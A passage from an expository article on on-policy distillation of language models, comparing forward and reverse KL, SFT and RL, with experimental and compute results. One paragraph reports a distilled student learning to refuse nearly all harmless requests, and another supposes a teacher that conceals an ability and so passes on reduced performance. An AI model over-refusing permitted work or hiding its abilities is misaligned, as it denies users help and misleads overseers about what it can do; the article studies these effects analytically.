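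Later tokens get little correction at first. The student reaches the sixth position with the right text before it only once in 100,000 attempts, so the push there starts at about 0.000006. But the right first token soon becomes common, so the second is corrected more often, and so on along the answer. With very small steps and a learning rate of 1, the complete answer reaches a probability of one half after roughly 20 units of time, compared with about 12 for SFT on the right answer and about 216,000 for RL. In this example, feedback on the student's own text takes less than twice as long as SFT, provided it is given token by token.

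*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) varies only whether each token's update depends on the rest of the answer, with the same teacher and source of text throughout. In its task, a student moves down a branching tree by choosing left or right *L* times, and only one path is correct. The teacher nearly always chooses correctly, except that after a wrong first turn it chooses at random. The student starts by choosing at random everywhere.

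When training scores the whole path by how well the student agrees with the teacher, the wrong first turn scores higher, because after it both models choose at random and so agree perfectly. On a deep enough tree, a single update makes the student take the wrong turn almost every time. The student then needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with *L*² to recover. With token-by-token scores, the student needs only about *L* log *L* updates.

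The same bias appeared when Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless ones. With whole-answer scores, the student learned to refuse nearly all of them, because refusals are short and formulaic and give the two models little to disagree about. Token-by-token scores brought the student's refusal rates closer to the teacher's. The failure is partly due to what the whole-answer score measures, since a pass-or-fail reward wouldn't favor the wrong turn. They also construct a task where the bias helps by steering the student to a solution on which it already agrees with the teacher.

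### A token the student almost never picks

The reverse KL formula still contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*) that slowed RL in the two-answer calculation. If the student gives the right token a probability of 0.0001 and the teacher gives it 0.99, the difference of log-ratios is 13.8, but the push is only 0.0014. Making the token ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to that difference, so the push shrinks almost in proportion to *p*.

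Forward KL gives a push of *q* − *p*, which is 0.9899 here and doesn't shrink as *p* falls. SFT on text sampled from the teacher has the same average push, so it minimizes forward KL. On-policy distillation can also use forward KL if the program compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token instead of only the one the student picked.

| Training signal | Push at *p* = 0.0001 | Time to reach *p* = 0.5 |
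|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, teacher at 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 units |
| Reverse KL, teacher at 0.99 | 0.0014 | About 790 units |
| RL, reward of 1 for the right token | 0.0001 | 10,017 units |

Strauss and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently rare token, reverse KL takes far longer than forward KL. With two possible tokens, the minimum time grows almost in proportion to 1/*p*. But their bound weakens as the vocabulary grows. With 150,000 tokens, the exponent on 1/*p* falls from 1 to about 0.08, which is too small to matter at *p* = 0.0001.

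Their experiment is therefore better evidence for real models. They collected 96 functions that Python libraries added between October 2024 and April 2025, and trained a September 2024 model, the student, to complete programs that needed them. The teacher was a larger model that they had fine-tuned to know the functions. On prompts where the student gave the start of the right name a probability of at most 0.1%, forward KL quickly brought it to the teacher's success rate, while reverse KL was much slower. An equal mixture of the two did about as well as forward KL. Poor sampling can't explain the difference, because they compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary. If they had scored only the sampled tokens, as Thinking Machines does, the student would also have had to sample the name by chance before getting any feedback on it.

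Thinking Machines recognizes this limit and usually runs SFT first, which makes new tokens probable enough for reverse KL to work on them.

On mathematics problems that the students could already sometimes solve, however, Strauss and colleagues found that reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better, and its advantage grew with the size of the teacher. They suggest that forward KL pushes a small student to imitate reasoning it can't carry out, whereas reverse KL favors valid solutions the student already tends to write. If so, forward KL can create forgone reward in the same way that SFT on a teacher's solutions does.

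### The same feedback on different text

SFT usually uses forward KL and on-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, so a difference in their results can come from the divergence rather than the training text. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the divergence and the text independently. They trained one-billion-parameter Llama students with eight-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, always with feedback on every token.

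The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's own text and 73% with the teacher's. The choice of divergence mattered more than the source of the text. Forward KL gave 71–73% with either kind of text and at both learning rates, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Reverse KL was also more sensitive to the source of the text and usually did better with the student's own.

These answers averaged about 100 tokens, so errors had little chance to compound. On mathematics problems with solutions of about 600 tokens, training on the student's own text with reverse KL at the lower learning rate worked best, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once.

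Training on the student's own text had a clearer advantage on a harder arithmetic task that wasn't part of the training, where it raised accuracy by 10–15% with both divergences. The advantage didn't reliably last through another 300 steps of RL, after which the best models were those that had learned from the teacher's text. For short tasks like these, the density of feedback seems to explain more of the difference between SFT and RL than the source of the text does.

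### A teacher that makes mistakes

The student's own text has a stronger theoretical advantage when the teacher is unreliable. Sriraman and colleagues, who showed that SFT on a noisy expert's demonstrations can need exponentially many of them on long tasks, also prove that a learner can match the clean, noise-free expert without this growth. To do so, it writes the rollouts itself and asks the noisy expert what it would do at each step. With *H* steps and a noise rate of η, and leaving out constants, the number of rollouts it needs is at most

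$$\frac{H^2\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2}$$

Here ε limits how far the learner's rollouts may still differ from the clean expert's, and Π is again the set of policies training can choose from.

The separation arises because a corrupted step in a demonstration changes everything after it, while a corrupted judgment of the student's rollout affects no other judgment, since the text continues with the student's token. With a noise rate of 1% and 1,000 steps, nearly every demonstration contains a corrupted step, but 99% of the judgments are still uncorrupted.

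The guarantee assumes that Π contains the clean expert's policy and that the learner knows both η and the distribution of the noise. If the learner doesn't know the noise, Sriraman and colleagues require the clean expert to be deterministic, and the noise to be rare enough and spread over enough actions that the right action is always the noisy expert's most probable one. Under those conditions, the number of rollouts doesn't depend on *H*. Their algorithms keep a weight for every policy in Π, which is impossible for a real network, so they used a simpler version based on gradient updates in their experiments.

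Those experiments also show that scoring the student's own text isn't always enough. On the task of adding 31 numbers, neither SFT nor ordinary on-policy distillation learned anything from the noisy expert. The version that reached perfect accuracy had the student always write its most probable token instead of sampling. On GSM8K with the teacher at its ordinary temperature, all the on-policy methods did substantially better than SFT.

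### Comparisons at stated compute

In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, An Yang, Anfeng Li and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison between on-policy distillation and RL. They took an eight-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teachers' answers by SFT and trained it further with one method or the other. Distillation gave a higher score with a tenth of the GPU time. In October 2025, Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with further SFT. The table shows both comparisons and two results from a larger study in November 2026. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

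| Student and task | SFT or RL | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024, starting at 55.0% | RL: 67.6%, 17,920 GPU hours | 74.4%, 1,800 GPU hours |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024, starting at 60% after SFT | More SFT: about 70%, an estimated 1,500 exaFLOPs | 70%, 166 exaFLOPs |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, programming, separate 8B teacher | RL: 46.4%, 0.6 exaFLOP | 36.7% at best, 45.7 exaFLOPs |
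| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics, RL-trained copy of the student as teacher | RL: 33.9%, 10.1 exaFLOPs | The same score, 0.2 exaFLOP |

The Qwen3 team also reports that distillation increased the share of AIME problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, while RL didn't. But the increase from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 problems is only one more problem out of 30. The 1,800 hours also exclude training the teacher, which had itself been through RL.

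Extrapolating from an SFT run on 400,000 prompts, Thinking Machines estimated that SFT would need about two million prompts to reach 70%. On-policy distillation used about 77,000. It reduces compute ninefold if the teacher's answers for SFT already exist, and about thirtyfold if the teacher still has to generate them. Thinking Machines also estimated from the Qwen3 figures, without running RL for this comparison, that RL would take about as much compute as the extra SFT.

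*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results for on-policy distillation (OPD). It counts every operation, including the teacher's. With a separately trained teacher, GRPO usually reached higher accuracy than OPD for the same computation, on both mathematics and programming. The students' answers also tended to grow until they hit the length limit.

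GRPO did better even on training problems that the student had failed 32 times in a row and the teacher usually solved, where a teacher should help most. But 32 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to about 9%, so the student could still solve some of these problems during GRPO training, and learning from those successes could help it solve others.

Part of the disagreement with the earlier results comes from how compute is counted. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 32 billion, the teacher's scoring makes each token require nearly five times as many operations as in GRPO. Thinking Machines points out that computers can score tokens in parallel, so counting operations makes the method look more demanding than it is in practice. The difference in counting doesn't explain why the students often ended with lower accuracy. Starting from a student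 that had been through SFT didn't change the result. With one rollout per problem instead of eight, distillation beat GRPO on mathematics but not on programming. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that dense feedback reduces the compute needed for training.

Results are much more consistent when the teacher is a copy of the student that has already been through RL. Liu and colleagues recovered the teacher's score with a fiftieth of the computation RL had used, and Thinking Machines recovered one in fewer than ten updates after RL had taken 70. In both cases RL had already found the behavior the student was copying, and the figures leave out the computation that took. Distillation reduces the total only when it produces something the RL run didn't. For example, Liu and colleagues trained one copy on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled both into a single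 student. The whole process took 42% less computation than training one model on both subjects with GRPO.

The dense feedback can also come from the student itself. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) turns pass-or-fail rewards into token-level feedback by having the model revise its own attempts. With an equal sampling budget, this method outperformed GRPO on average across mathematics tests. Doubling GRPO's budget raised GRPO's average only from 51.7% to 52.3%, still below the self-distillation method's average.

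### What stays uncorrected

On-policy distillation stops changing the student once it matches the teacher, however much reward the teacher forgoes. A mediocre teacher therefore reduces a better student to its own level, as mediocre demonstrations do in SFT. If a teacher concealed an ability, the student would learn only the performance the teacher showed. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behavior to which the teacher assigns high probability. This prevents the student from exploiting the score, but it doesn't correct the teacher's mistakes.

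In practice, a student can exceed the ceiling. In one run, Liu and colleagues trained a student that scored 51% on mathematics with a teacher that scored 40%, and they don't know why. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to exceed the teacher by design. It compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before RL, and pushes the student further in the direction of the difference. But if the teacher's RL reinforced a mediocre method, going further in that direction wouldn't lead to a better one.

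Distillation also can't directly correct what the student would do in situations it never enters. With either divergence, the push on a token is multiplied by the probability that the student writes the text leading up to it. A situation that arises once in a million attempts therefore gets a millionth of the push it would get if it arose in every attempt.

Some of what the student learns in situations it enters can carry over to situations it doesn't. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and the student came close to its teacher's score on AIME. That teacher was an RL-trained copy of the student, so the two already had much in common.

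Forward KL can also make a route available to the student that it never takes now, provided the teacher favors each step along it. If the teacher avoids the route too, neither divergence will lead the student to it, even if the student could follow it and earn more reward. A person who knows the route could still write a demonstration of it for SFT.
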